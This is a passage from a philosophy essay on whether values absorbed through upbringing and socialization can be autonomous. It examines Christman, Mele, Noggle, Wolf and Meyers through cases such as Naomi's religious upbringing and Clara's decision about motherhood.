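Christman illustrates the test with a woman devoted to revolutionary activities. She discovers that she is devoted only because captors once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow the cause on learning this, her autonomy is in question. But a person can think her parents were too strict and still accept how she turned out. This resolves the problem of the piano lessons, because the test now depends on the person's attitude to the trait in light of its history, and she may still hate the history.

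The reflection Christman requires is piecemeal. A person examines one part of her character at a time and never has to stand outside everything she cares about. This helps with the case of Hana, the teenager who could judge her plans for escape only by values her parents and community had given her. She can ask whether what they taught her about marriage fits what they taught her about honesty, and she may reject one of the two.

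Alice's case also causes less trouble for Christman's test. She is alienated from her craving now, so it is not autonomous, whatever she once planned. Christman adds that an autonomous person must be able to alter a trait only if she feels alienated from it. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this account allows someone to lead an autonomous life even if she could never give up her basic commitments. Christman's position here is close to Mele's condition.

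### Why non-alienation replaced identification

Frankfurt and Dworkin had required that a person identify with her desires. Christman objects that "identify" is ambiguous. It can mean acknowledging that a trait is part of oneself, which is too weak, since an addict may admit that his craving is part of him and be no freer for it. It can also mean wholeheartedly approving of the trait, which is too strong, since people have many authentic traits that they do not fully approve of. Christman thinks that some inner conflict is inevitable and that an ironic acceptance of it may be healthy. Ruth, for example, might find a few of the Sabbath rules faintly absurd and keep them with a smile, neither wholeheartedly endorsing them nor wishing to repudiate them.

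The lower standard also has a practical advantage, because a theory that demands more self-approval than most people can manage makes it easier to overrule many ordinary choices.

Quante argues that the change is no improvement, because Christman compares only the two extremes. A person who reflects on a trait may approve of it, reject it or remain neutral. Her approval can be qualified or wholehearted, and her rejection mild or so deep that it impairs her ability to act. Christman sometimes writes as if any alienation makes a trait non-autonomous and sometimes as if only deep alienation does. On the first reading, the test is about as demanding as the one it replaced, and on the second, it excludes hardly anyone except people too divided to present a settled sense of themselves to others.

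Quante also objects that a woman who judges one of her own traits to be bad is already exercising autonomy, because she is using the capacity for critical self-evaluation that he considers essential to it. Her autonomy suffers only if rejecting the trait disrupts her ability to act. He would therefore stop searching for a complete list of conditions and presume that people are autonomous unless there is a specific reason for doubt, which may lie in how they were brought up.

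Christman does need to explain how much alienation is too much. The objection about negative verdicts is less damaging, because it concerns whether the person governs herself rather than which values are hers. When Ruth rejects the shame about her body, her judgement shows that she governs herself, but the shame is still not one of her values. Quante's presumption is a sensible rule for deciding whose choices to respect, but it doesn't specify which facts about an upbringing should defeat it, and that is what people disagree about.

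### Norms too deep to resist

Paul Benson raised the best-known objection to Christman's 1991 account that same year. He describes an eighteen-year-old college student who does excellent work, has many friends and leads an active life, yet regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body shape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she has absorbed from the fashion industry the idea that her worth depends on her appearance. Benson thinks the norm is so deeply ingrained that she would not have resisted it even if she had watched herself acquire it. Her desire to have the right look would then be autonomous on Christman's test, which seems wrong to many philosophers.

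The 2009 version does not clearly change the result. The student is unhappy with her body, but alienation would require her to turn against the norm. If she learned where the norm came from, she might reply that everybody's taste comes from somewhere.

Killmister defends Christman with the point about a hidden, pre-social self. If the beauty norms are only part of what the student absorbed, she can test them against her other commitments, such as her respect for friends whose looks she never thinks about. Norms she manages to reconcile with the rest of her outlook have plausibly become authentic for her. If other people instilled everything she values, a critic who rejects her verdict on the norms is appealing to a pre-social self, an idea most of Christman's critics reject. Killmister concludes that these critics should accept that even values instilled this way can in principle be autonomous.

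This argument defeats appeals to what the student would have wanted without any socialization, but not the objections that the norm is false or that she has never learned how to question it. Killmister leaves room for such objections, since she defends only the use of historical reflection and thinks autonomy requires more than Christman asks for. The student's case also can't refute Christman simply because the verdict seems wrong. Khader (2020) observes that feminist philosophers have different intuitions about these cases. Some think a woman who reflectively endorses wifely submission shows that traditional lives can be autonomous, while others think any theory with this result must be mistaken.

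Christman himself describes the opposite failure of reflection. In Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, Jude loves his cousin Sue but is still married to his estranged wife, Arabella. He breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of Sue leaving. When he reflects, his Christian upbringing leads him to treat these feelings as a friend's concern for a relative, and he becomes alienated from his own love. Unlike the student, who fails to reject an absorbed norm, Jude rejects something that seems to be his own because he judges it by a norm he absorbed.

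Christman guards against both errors mainly by requiring that nothing distort the person's reflection. His examples of distortion include drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation that keeps a person from considering other ideas, and an education that severely limits her chances to ask questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. The education clause would cover a child raised in a closed sect but probably not a successful college student, and it is hard to say whether it covers Jude. If we stretched it to include everyone whose upbringing made a norm seem obvious, hardly anyone's reflection would count. Killmister also notes that the condition is hard to reconcile with Christman's earlier claim that no process by itself rules out autonomy, because we now seem to need a standard of distortion that does not depend on what the person accepts.

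### Passing the test without reflecting

Christman denies that the capacity to reflect is enough for autonomy, because someone may never use it and so go on acting from traits she would find unacceptable if she examined them. But a person who never reflects still passes his test if she would accept her values on examining them. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this too extreme, since someone could spend her whole life in the "deepest dogmatic slumber" and count as fully autonomous. The reviewer thinks autonomy requires at least some actual reflection.

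The reviewer also sees a conflict with Christman's politics. Christman wants citizens to be able to speak for themselves, including those who endorse traditional and authoritarian ways of life. If imagined reflection is enough, others can decide for a citizen what she would accept, which makes it harder to explain why her own voice should have special authority.

Actually reflecting on a commitment can weaken it, which counts in Christman's favour. He imagines a woman who tells her long-time partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to the relationship. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake them both. A theory that required everyone to reconsider their deepest attachments in this way would require them to weaken those attachments. It would also be odd to say that a father's love for his children is not his own until he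 has examined it.

The more serious problem with imagined reflection is that its outcome is hard to determine. Quante points out that we can predict it in two ways. If we start from the person's actual psychology, our prediction will include any blind spots her upbringing left her with. If we rely instead on general assumptions about what people would reject, we ignore her own life story, which the test was supposed to respect. For a norm that someone has never examined, the test's result will often be little better than a guess.

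### Whether the origin matters at all

Weimer doubts that Christman's later account is still historical in the required sense, because how a person would react to learning about her past depends on what her mind is like now. Brainwashers secretly gave Beth, a philosopher, the values of her colleague Ann. Beth's new devotion to work may be so strong that she would be grateful for the brainwashing if she found out about it. Ann, who acquired the same values in the ordinary way, would not be alienated from them either. Unless the brainwashing counts as distorting Beth's reflection, both women pass the test despite their very different histories. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy, Christman grants that it is unclear whether a focus on personal history avoids the problems of theories that rely on reflection alone.

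Valdman (2011), in *Autonomy, History, and the Origins of Our Desires*, responds that how a person acquired a desire has no bearing on her autonomy. Her autonomy depends instead on whether she has since deliberated about the desire and decided that it is worth keeping and acting on. On this view, Ruth's duty became her own in her twenties, when she had doubts, thought them through and resolved to keep the Sabbath, regardless of what her parents did when she was four. Beth's new values are not her own when she wakes up with them, but they could become her own in the same way.

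Valdman's proposal suits absorbed norms in one respect, because people don't control how they acquire their first values but nearly all of them can think about those values later. But it disqualifies anything a person has never deliberated about, including the father's unexamined love. It also makes a desire's authenticity depend ultimately on the person's decision, which she may make by standards she absorbed along with the desire. If Beth deliberates with Ann's values, she will probably decide to keep them.

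Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy and History*, replies that Valdman and the theorists who insist on proper origins both demand too much, since many autonomous desires lack the right origin, deliberate engagement, or both. He revises Mele's account to allow several ways for a desire to become a person's own. That seems right about ordinary lives. Ruth's Sabbath observance may be her own because she thought it through, and her love for her sister because it grew over years without giving her reason to question it. However, a theory with several routes to ownership has to explain why each one counts, and why values instilled by a cult wouldn't qualify under the most lenient one.

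### The verdict on Meredith

Whether Christman counts Meredith's wish for breast surgery as autonomous depends on how she would react to its history. Suppose that she thinks about it for some weeks, both with her partner and away from him, and traces the wish to his remark and to the pictures of women she grew up with. If she comes to feel constrained by the wish and judges that it has no place in a life she could accept as hers, it is not autonomous, even if she was content with it before. On Frankfurt's account, that earlier contentment would have been enough to make the wish her own. Christman counts it as her own if she sees exactly where it came from and still has no desire to repudiate it, as long as nothing distorted her thinking. Julie's refusal passes under the same conditions, which Killmister assumes it would meet unless we learned something bizarre about her past.

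It is harder to say what would count as distortion in Meredith's case. Killmister's list of Christman's examples includes uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and the lack of a minimal education, and nothing suggests that any of them applies to Meredith. Christman also mentions manipulation but doesn't define it, so if Meredith's partner had spent months hinting that he might leave her for someone prettier, we would not know whether her acceptance of the wish still counted under his test.

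## Telling ordinary upbringing from indoctrination

To apply Christman's test, we need to know which influences distort a person's reflection, and early childhood influences are the hardest to classify. Good teachers and indoctrinators both give children values before the children can assess them. The philosopher of education Richard Peters called this the paradox of moral education. Teachers want children to grow up to act on reasons, but Peters concluded from the work of psychologists such as Jean Piaget that giving a young child reasons for a rule has very little effect. Children therefore have to "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Abdullayeva (2020) argues in *Educating for Autonomy* that autonomy raises the same paradox, because adults who train a child's habits also pass on their own aims.

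Peters answered that habits need not be blind. Someone can take off her shoes at the door automatically and still understand that the rule keeps the floor clean. Abdullayeva replies that even intelligent habits promote autonomy only if they are the person's own. A cult member may also understand what each rule is for and apply it cleverly to new situations.

A strict but loving religious home is a harder case than a cult. Suppose Naomi grew up in a Calvinist family that went to church twice every Sunday and allowed no dancing or television. Her parents were affectionate and answered her questions patiently, though always from the Bible, and she knew losing her faith would grieve them. At thirty she still believes what they taught her and wants to raise her children the same way.

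### Four criteria of indoctrination

Philosophers of education have tried to define indoctrination by the teacher's method, the content taught, the teacher's intention or the outcome for the pupil. Michael Hand favours method. According to John Tillson's *Autonomy, Rationality and Religious Initiation*, Hand understands indoctrination as non-rational persuasion and doubts that parents do significant harm when young children simply defer to them. That suggests we should judge Naomi's parents leniently. But non-rational persuasion can't be enough for indoctrination, because a father who frowns at a two-year-old for biting and praises her when she stops also persuades her without giving reasons.

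Tillson's own case against bringing children up in a faith relies more on content. Wareham (2024) objects that Tillson largely equates initiation into faith with instilling beliefs of a distinctive kind, and so may miss some of its harms. Judging by content also fails when the teaching is true. For example, a biology teacher who humiliates pupils who ask for evidence of evolution may leave the class holding a correct theory as dogma.

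Ivan Snook proposed that a teacher indoctrinates pupils by intending them to believe something regardless of the evidence. But parents in an isolated sect may have no such intention. They may think they are teaching facts and be willing to discuss them, while their children never meet anyone who disagrees and grow up unable to take an objection seriously. Michael Garnett's *Freedom and Indoctrination* (2015) approaches the distinction between education and indoctrination through independence from "foreign wills", meaning other people's wills. This explains why manipulation is objectionable, but parents also impose a foreign will when they put a protesting child to bed.

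Under the outcome criterion, people are indoctrinated if they end up with closed minds. That includes the sect's children, but it also wrongly includes a boy whose teachers encouraged debate and who became a fanatic through his own reading.

These counterexamples suggest identifying indoctrination by both a fault in how a person acquired a value and a fault in how she now holds it. Alfred Mele's theory uses both, without relying on the value's content or the teacher's intention.

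### Mele's theory of compelled values

Mele set out the theory in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), which is also the source of the case of Ann and Beth. Ann works long hours and has given up outside interests for her profession, while her colleague Beth limits her hours because she values a rounded life. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he has psychologists identify the hierarchy of values that makes Ann work so hard. Neuroscientists then secretly implant it in Beth and erase her competing values. When Beth reflects on her new way of life, she fully supports it.

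Mele calls the women "psychological twins". If Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, their present states of mind cannot explain the difference, so it must lie in how they acquired their values. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) uses "value" in a thin sense, in which a person values something just by being motivated toward it and believing it to be good.

A value is compelled, in a special sense that Mele marks with an asterisk, if it meets four conditions:

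1. The person acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise her values.
2. As a result, she is practically unable to shed it.
3. She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
4. She does not have, and did not have earlier, other attitudes that would support her identifying with the value, unless those attitudes are themselves compelled.

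Mele holds that a compelled value is not authentically the person's own. But Weimer notes that Mele presents his conditions for compulsion only as sufficient, so a value that doesn't meet all of them may still be inauthentic.

A person is practically unable to shed a value when she cannot create the conditions that would allow her to shed it and those conditions will not arise on their own. This inability alone does not make the value compelled. A devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children, but if he came to care about them through his own experience and judgement, his caring is not compelled, because nothing bypassed his capacities.

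The third condition exempts people who arrange their own loss of control, as Odysseus did when he had his crew keep him on board while they passed the sirens. In *Epistemic Autonomy and Externalism*, Carter compares two drivers who crash under the influence of hallucinogenic drugs. Most philosophers who write about responsibility would excuse the driver who was forced to take the drugs, but not the one who chose to. The fourth condition protects values that fit what a person already cares about. If Beth had long wished to be more industrious, she would have had a reason of her own to welcome her new devotion to work.

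Mele requires only that a person lack a certain kind of bad history. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of values and the power to shed any of them. He thinks that if such a being is possible, she could possess her values autonomously even though she has no past. So Mele does not disqualify Naomi's values merely because she had no part in choosing them.

A person can be free of compelled values and still govern herself badly. Das (2018), in *A Critique of Alfred R Mele's Work on Autonomous Agents*, reports that Mele considers three conditions together sufficient for psychological autonomy: the person has no compelled motives, her beliefs help her deliberate in an informed way about whatever concerns her, and she deliberates reliably. If Naomi's parents hid from her how other people live, her values might still be her own even though her choices were poorly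 informed.

### The child who fears hell

In Mele's example of compulsion in childhood, a child's parents describe in graphic detail the torments that await anyone who questions God's existence. She develops unshakable religious beliefs. The stories bypass her ability to believe on the basis of evidence, which plays no part in her adopting or keeping the beliefs. She didn't ask for this treatment. If the only attitudes that support her faith are a dread of damnation and a wish to be safe from it, and the stories gave her both, her commitment to the faith is compelled.

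Naomi's parents also taught her before she could weigh what they said, so on a strict reading they bypassed her capacities too. Whether her faith is compelled depends mainly on Mele's second and fourth conditions. It is not compelled if she could give it up were she to come to doubt it. Even if she could not, she may have come to admire, as an adult, how members of the church cared for her dying grandmother. That admiration would be her own and would support her faith, so the faith would still not meet all of Mele's conditions.

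This seems roughly right, but it has two odd consequences. Affection can bind a child to a faith as firmly as terror, so Naomi's home does no better than the frightening one on the second condition. And if the frightened child grew up to admire the church's charity, her faith would also fall outside the conditions as stated, even if fear were still the main thing keeping her in it. Mele could reply that his conditions do not cover every kind of compulsion, but he would then need to explain this kind.

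### Whether respect for evidence is also compelled

Stefaan Cuypers argues in *The trouble with externalist compatibilist autonomy* (2006) that Mele's theory faces an "insurmountable problem". Killmister credits him with an objection about childhood similar to the one below, which she develops more fully.

1. To control her own mental life, a person must care about evidence and reasons.
2. Adults instil this respect for evidence in her before she can reason, and so bypass her capacities.
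3. She did not arrange this, and as an adult she is practically unable to shed the attitude, because it is part of how she thinks about everything else.
4. She can endorse the attitude only by reasoning in a way that already relies on it.
5. So her respect for evidence is compelled, and it cannot rescue any other value that would otherwise count as compelled.

If this is correct, Mele must condemn good education along with bad. Suppose Julie, who cannot give up her parents' early lesson about women's looks, examines it and finds it highly reasonable. Her judgment cannot make the lesson her own, because her parents also instilled the respect for reasons that she used to reach it. Mele would have to deny that she acted autonomously, although she was using the abilities that autonomy is supposed to require.

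Mele replied to Cuypers in 2008 that the objection blurs the requirement that the person be unable to shed the value. This is a good answer to the charge that all early teaching compels, because many people abandon their parents' manners, politics and religion. But it does not answer Killmister, who chose attitudes that people cannot shed, such as trust in mathematical proof.

Mele's own wording allows a better reply, because the capacities in his first condition may be "relatively modest" and young children have some. In his 2025 paper he describes Mickey, a kind little boy who is only just becoming morally responsible but has already changed his behaviour after learning from its consequences. Similarly, a toddler who looks for her ball where she last saw it is already using evidence. Adults who encourage her to look engage this ability, whereas stories about hell are meant to stop her from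 using it. The second condition also requires that the bypassing be what makes the person unable to shed the value. An adult may instead be unable to give up her respect for evidence because she relies on it every day and it keeps helping her find things out.

This reply conflicts with Mele's view, as Killmister reads him, that capacities that have not yet developed count as bypassed. He would have to drop that claim, or at least restrict it to teaching that ignores or blocks whatever ability the child has. It would then be harder to tell which values are compelled from the age at which a child learned them, since a parent may engage a child's judgement about one rule and override it about another on the same afternoon.

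Weimer's work on how people keep their values suggests another difference between respect for evidence and the fear of hell. To hold a value autonomously, Weimer argues, a person must be able to recognize when new information calls for rethinking it, and to rethink it rationally. Martin Luther reportedly said of his protest against the Church that he could do no other, and Weimer does not think this inability made Luther's convictions any less autonomous. But suppose that on the night before his hearing Luther had received reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the Bible passages on which his views rested. If his convictions had left him unable to understand that evidence and weigh it sincerely, we might begin to doubt that he held them autonomously.

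Respect for evidence helps a person meet this requirement, while a terror of doubt prevents it. Naomi may meet it even though she has never seriously considered leaving her church. We would need to know whether she could follow a serious argument against one of its teachings to the end, or would stop listening at the thought of her parents' grief.

### Judging an upbringing by the agent it prepares for

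Ishtiyaque Haji and Cuypers judge early upbringing by how the values it instills affect the child's later agency. According to Mele, they distinguish an initial childhood stage of moral agency from a later stage in which the person has developed into a free agent. At first, a child has no outlook of her own against which to judge what adults teach her. Haji and Cuypers therefore call her first values authentic only in a relational sense, as long as neither the values nor the way she acquired them will undermine her responsibility for what she later does.

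This removes the difficulty about respect for evidence. A child needs to care about reasons to become a responsible adult, so teaching her to care about them does not make her inauthentic, however little choice she has. It also explains what is wrong with the stories about hell if they leave her unable to consider reasons that conflict with her fear.

Naomi's home may do well by this standard. Strict parents who expect a child to keep promises, admit faults and consider others can prepare her for responsibility better than parents who expect nothing. They would fail her if they taught her that the pastor's word settles every moral question, because she would not learn to weigh moral reasons herself.

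The account may be circular, because Haji and Cuypers also hold that people are responsible only for what they do from authentic motives. They can avoid this by describing the damage in other terms, such as a loss of self-control or of the ability to understand moral reasons. More seriously, someone can be fully responsible while living by a value that seems imposed on her. Suppose Meredith's mother taught her that a woman is worth only as much as her looks. Meredith may still know right from wrong, control herself and deserve blame when she lies. Her upbringing would then pass the account's test, even though the lesson about looks is the reason people doubt that her wish for surgery is her own.

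Abdullayeva prefers a similar test based on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that a child has a right to an open future. This test is stricter on Naomi's parents, because they might raise a responsible woman and still leave her unfit for any life outside the church.

### Noggle on how a first self forms

Robert Noggle thinks that a self forms gradually, as a child's beliefs and concerns become stable and coherent enough to guide her. She did not choose these beliefs and concerns, but they become hers by making up her first self, and there is no earlier self for them to displace. Early upbringing looks like a threat to authenticity only if a self must be authentic from the very beginning, and Noggle rejects that assumption. Nobody could meet such a requirement, because a person would have to exist already in order to choose what her first self is made of. Later changes are authentic if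 they come about through the self that already exists.

Beth differs from an ordinary child because she already had a settled self, and the neuroscientists overrode it. Naomi's parents overrode nothing comparable when they taught her to pray at three. If her faith was among the concerns from which her first self formed, it is her own, and changing it later on reflection would not show that it had been alien all along.

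But a child may learn to fear hell just as early. If the fear helps to form her first self, Noggle seems committed to calling it her own, whereas telling a sceptical fifteen-year-old the same things about hell could count as an attack on the self she already has. Indoctrination would then produce more authentic values if it began in early childhood. In B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, the members of a community can do whatever they choose because their upbringing has conditioned them to want only what they can have. If the conditioning starts early enough, their contentment is authentic on Noggle's account.

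Noggle could accept this and say that such people lack competence instead. If a person's first self includes a terror of doubt, that terror is a value of her own, but it makes her bad at governing herself. This position is coherent and would shift much of the criticism of indoctrination from whether people's values are their own to the skills that education can build or stunt.

### Wolf's JoJo

Susan Wolf, in "Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility" (1987), describes someone whose upbringing harmed him in this way without leaving him in conflict with himself. JoJo is the favourite son of Jo the First, a sadistic dictator. He spends his childhood at his father's side, admires him and absorbs his values. As a ruler, he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim, though nobody forces him to. When he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers that he does.

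Frankfurt would say that JoJo's cruelty is his own. Wolf agrees that it comes from his "deep self," but doubts that he is responsible for it. She thinks responsibility also requires sanity, which she defines as the ability to recognize and appreciate the world for what it is, including the difference between right and wrong. JoJo's childhood deprived him of that ability, so he cannot correct his values by reflecting on them.

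The case therefore counts against treating responsibility and ownership as the same thing. If Wolf is right, JoJo's upbringing made his values fully his own but also left him unfit to be held responsible for them. Haji and Cuypers would have to call the values inauthentic because he is unfit to be held responsible for them, even though the values don't suppress any others he has.

Michael McKenna has made the related suggestion that it is "just dumb luck" which values young children start with, so how they acquired them does not affect their responsibility for their earliest actions. He thinks the content of the values matters, because some are so objectionable that they impair moral agency. Mele agrees that some values might prevent a child from understanding moral reasons, but thinks how the child acquired them matters too. If manipulators gave Mickey, a kind young child, a rascal's values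 overnight, and he was gleefully unkind to a playmate the next morning, it would seem unfair to blame him, because he had helped a little to shape his old values and would hardly have acted that way without the manipulators.

Wolf's test requires a judgement about what is really wrong, and people who disagree about religion may not agree on that. A critic who thinks Naomi's church is mistaken about dancing cannot conclude that she is like JoJo, because an ordinary moral mistake does not show that she is unable to correct it. A better test would be how she responded if her brother left the church and the elders told the family to stop eating with him. She might obey and still see that he was hurt, and that his hurt was a reason against the rule. If she could see only a sinner getting what he deserved, her upbringing would have damaged her moral understanding on this matter, even if she remained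 perceptive and fair about everything else.

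## Skills of self-discovery and self-direction: Meyers's autonomy competency

A home like Naomi's gives a child abilities as well as values. Her parents may have taught her to notice what she feels and talk about it, or to distrust any feeling that conflicts with the sermon. The feminist philosopher Diana Tietjens Meyers argues that whether a value is a person's own depends on such abilities. She developed this view in a 1987 paper and in the book *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989), and later applied it to motherhood and female genital cutting.

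### An authentic self that emerges

Meyers starts from the ordinary difference between doing what one wants and doing what one really wants. Other philosophers had tried to explain this difference by looking for a part of the self that socialization has not touched. Charles (2006), in *The Limits of 'Autonomy' for Feminist Theory*, sets out Meyers's two objections to this search. The first is that nobody can strip away everything other people have taught her. The second is that even if someone could, she would only uncover a finished self and would have no say in what she became.

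Meyers instead treats autonomy as a competency, like cooking, made up of coordinated skills that people have to different degrees. In self-discovery, a person uses these skills to find out what she feels, wants and values. In self-definition, she decides which of her traits to keep, strengthen or change. In self-direction, she acts on what she has found and decided. Her authentic self is the changing collection of traits that emerges as she uses these skills, and a value is authentic if it emerges in the same way.

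Meyers's example is James, who is becoming superficial because he takes on too many projects. If he notices this and dislikes it, he can drop some projects and pursue the others in more depth, which will gradually change his character. Upbringing may have given James both his restlessness and his dislike of superficiality, but what he does about them also shapes who he is. Meyers can therefore reject the socialization argument's premise that upbringing produces the self.

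### The skills at work on motherhood

Suppose Clara is thirty-two. Her family has always assumed she will have children, and she has assumed it too. Meyers lists seven skills in a chapter of Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), and Clara could apply each of them to this expectation.

| Skill | What Clara does with it |
|---|---|
| Introspection | She notices that a negative pregnancy test leaves her relieved as well as disappointed. |
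| Memory | She recalls how much she enjoyed the summer she spent looking after her nephew, and what her aunt said about giving up her job. |
| Communication | She asks an old friend whether she seems to want a child or her mother's approval. |
| Imagination | She pictures an ordinary weekday in ten years' time, with a child and without one. |
| Reasoning | She compares the two lives and asks whether fear of a lonely old age is a good reason to have a child. |
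| Self-nurturing | She keeps her confidence when she realizes that she has misunderstood herself for years. |
| Resolve | She keeps to her conclusion when relatives press her to change it. |

Clara might decide to have a child or decide not to. If she decides to have one, she will be doing what her family always expected, but the wish will now be her own.

Rejecting the norm does not prove autonomy either. In *Gender in the Mirror* (2002), Meyers discusses interviews with women about whether to have children. Some had always been certain they wanted children, some had always been certain they did not, and others kept putting off the decision. Meyers sees signs in all three groups that the women were not deciding autonomously, though she admits she knows too little to judge any individual woman. Those who were certain had decided early and never reconsidered. Those who delayed had in effect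 chosen between motherhood and their other goals without admitting it to themselves.

Meyers is more impressed by lesbian couples, who have to choose consciously whether to become parents, and by women who wrote memoirs about their struggle to decide. One photographer who chose not to have children came to think of herself as a midwife to the talents of younger photographers. Meyers thinks such images matter because a woman can hardly choose a life she cannot picture herself caring about.

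### Single decisions and life plans

Meyers distinguishes two kinds of autonomy by their scope. A person exercises episodic autonomy when she asks what she really wants to do in a particular situation and then does it. Programmatic autonomy concerns how she really wants to live. It requires a life plan, which may be a commitment to a career, a cause or another person, as long as it gives her life some direction.

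Someone can have episodic autonomy without programmatic autonomy. Clara might think carefully before turning down a job abroad, again before moving closer to her parents, and again before buying a house with a spare bedroom. Each decision satisfies her, but if she looked at all three together, she might realize that she had been preparing for a family she did not want. Meyers therefore denies that a series of autonomous decisions adds up to an autonomous life plan. The person has to examine the plan itself. This is especially important for norms about marriage, parenthood and religion, which can set the direction of a person's life before they question it.

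Programmatic autonomy can also be partial. A woman who had no choice about becoming a mother may still raise her child in a way that expresses her own values. Meyers also describes a clinically insane artist who has little control over his daily life, but whose art remains a "thread" of autonomy.

### What girls and boys learn

Meyers claims that gender socialization in Western societies trains some of these skills and stunts others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks this socialization encourages girls to be emotionally receptive and perceptive, which helps them with self-discovery but hinders self-definition and self-direction. Boys likely get more practice in choosing among public roles and sticking to their choices, but many grow up unable to discuss their feelings, so they probably have more trouble finding out what they want.

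Meyers nevertheless thinks that feminine socialization does more damage overall, because a woman who knows what she wants may give it up when other people disapprove. She cites studies that found women more likely than men to postpone career decisions until they knew whom they would marry and what their husbands would expect. These studies support the claim that upbringing can train the skills of autonomy unevenly. But they predate her 1989 book, so they are weak evidence about women who grew up later, and they describe averages, which cannot show how autonomous any particular woman is.

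Charles objects that Meyers's ranking of the sexes relies on a masculine ideal. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker calls this ideal the "career self", a person who manages her whole life as one project under her own control. Meyers can reply that devotion to one's children is as good a life plan as a profession. But she also thinks that full autonomy requires control over the general direction of one's life and an integrated personality, whose traits are consistent enough to supply steady reasons for action. That may be a reasonable ideal of self-government, but it is too demanding as a test of whether a person's values are her own. A woman can work out that she loves both her research and her children, and hold both values as her own, without ever fitting them into a single plan.

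### Female genital cutting

Female genital cutting is a hard case for Meyers because she wants to respect women's judgement without assuming that whatever they accept is their own choice. Meyers (2000), in *Feminism and Women's Autonomy*, considers practices ranging from initiation rites in parts of Africa and Asia to Western surgery meant to "correct" ambiguous genitalia. She finds that many women exercise effective agency when they go along with cutting, as others do when they resist it, and that resisters are not necessarily more autonomous.

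Her reason is that some women weigh what is at stake and conclude that tradition, the cohesion of their community, or marriage and children matter more to them than bodily integrity. Meyers thinks we would need far more agreement about values than we have before we could say that no such woman decides autonomously. This defence applies to women who decide for themselves and does not support cutting a small girl who has no say.

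Meyers also criticizes value-neutral accounts if they overlook that a well-integrated, smoothly functioning self might need "rigorous scrutiny and drastic overhaul". A woman may be at peace with cutting because she has never had the means to question it. Meyers therefore looks at education programmes that exercised the skills needed for such questioning. One encouraged women to explore their feelings about their sexuality and to take the complexity of those feelings seriously. Another invited them to empathize with women who had developed infections and with the families of women and girls who had died. A third asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but belonged to a different culture.

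The third exercise could help a woman separate her faith from a local custom without giving up the faith. Meyers calls the result "autonomy-within-culture", and contrasts it with teaching that alienates women from their culture and so disables the skills it should strengthen. But the choice of exercises can also favour one conclusion. If organizers asked participants to empathize with women injured by cutting but never with uncut women whom nobody would marry, they would be steering participants as well as training them. On Meyers's account, the measure of success is how well the women can judge the practice, and a fall in the number who accept it would not be enough to show that they judge it well.

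### Whether the skills can judge the norms that shaped them

Clara has to examine the expectation of motherhood with skills that the expectation has influenced. Meyers herself describes how romantic images of mothers and unflattering images of childless women bias a woman's introspection by making her longing for a child vivid and her doubts faint. Charles thinks Meyers's remedy ignores this problem. To try out a new picture of herself, a woman needs some distance from her present one, and a thoroughly absorbed norm leaves her with none. Charles follows the philosopher Susan Babbitt in thinking that some women must first have an experience that disrupts their whole sense of themselves. A divorce might do this, or an act of discrimination they cannot explain away.

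Such experiences change people, but their effect depends partly on the skills Meyers describes. After a divorce, one woman may conclude that she gave up too much for her husband, while another may conclude that she should have given up more. Meyers adds that a conversion could also turn someone into a mindless follower of a cult leader.

The skills also draw on different sources of information, so one can sometimes correct another. Clara may not notice her own doubts, but her friend may have seen that she changes the subject whenever anyone mentions babies. Keller (1997), in *Autonomy, Relationality, and Feminist Ethics*, bases a dialogical model of autonomy on Meyers's competency. However, conversation will not help much if all of Clara's friends share the same assumptions. Meyers claims only that women who have the full set of skills and use them regularly are less likely to submit to oppressive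 practices, and she accepts that no such capacity is failsafe. If a norm has biased all of a woman's skills the same way, she may mistake it for her own value every time she examines it.

### Whether self-respect brings in moral content

Meyers thinks people need self-respect to exercise autonomy competency. Someone who considers her own wishes worthless has little reason to find out what they are. Paul Benson classifies Meyers's account as weakly substantive because of this requirement. He himself treats a sense of one's own worth as a separate condition of autonomy.

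In the chapter Veltman and Piper published, Meyers replies that a theory can involve values in two ways. It can restrict what an autonomous person may choose, or it can rely on values in describing how she chooses. Meyers's theory does only the second. She compares it to the experimental method, which depends on values such as accurate data and replicable results but does not dictate what scientists will discover. Similarly, the skills Meyers describes require qualities such as self-esteem and resilience but leave open whether Clara becomes a mother.

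Contrary to one objection, Meyers does not require people to choose good lives, but on her account some values are harder to hold autonomously than others. A woman whose religion teaches her that she is worthless, for example, will find it hard to accept that teaching wholeheartedly and still have the self-esteem that autonomy skills involve. Meyers does not rule out this belief, but holding it tends to weaken the skills the woman would need to make it her own.

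### Skilled people with unexamined values

A person can have excellent skills and never use them to examine the values she has absorbed. Meyers imagines a woman who raises perfect children, or writes great novels, by standards other people have set. She may be perceptive, creative and tenacious in her work. Meyers says she may be acting admirably but is not acting autonomously if she never considers whether this life expresses her own desires and values.

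Charles objects that this excludes a contented conformist whose role suits her. Meyers allowed in 1989 that the competency can operate mostly in the background, as a readiness to notice and deal with signs of inner discord. If a mother has this readiness and no discord arises, it is unclear why her devotion to her children would be less her own than Clara's considered decision. Charles concludes that Meyers ends up trusting conscious reasoning more than feeling, despite the importance she gives to emotion.

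Meyers says that we cannot presume an unexamined life plan to be autonomous, which is reasonable because contentment may come from a lack of alternatives. Her stronger claim, that a plan is not autonomous if the person pursues it without assessing whether it fits her authentic self, is harder to defend. Like Valdman's requirement of deliberation, it would disqualify many people's deepest attachments, whereas Christman's test of imagined reflection would not.

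### Killmister's five dimensions

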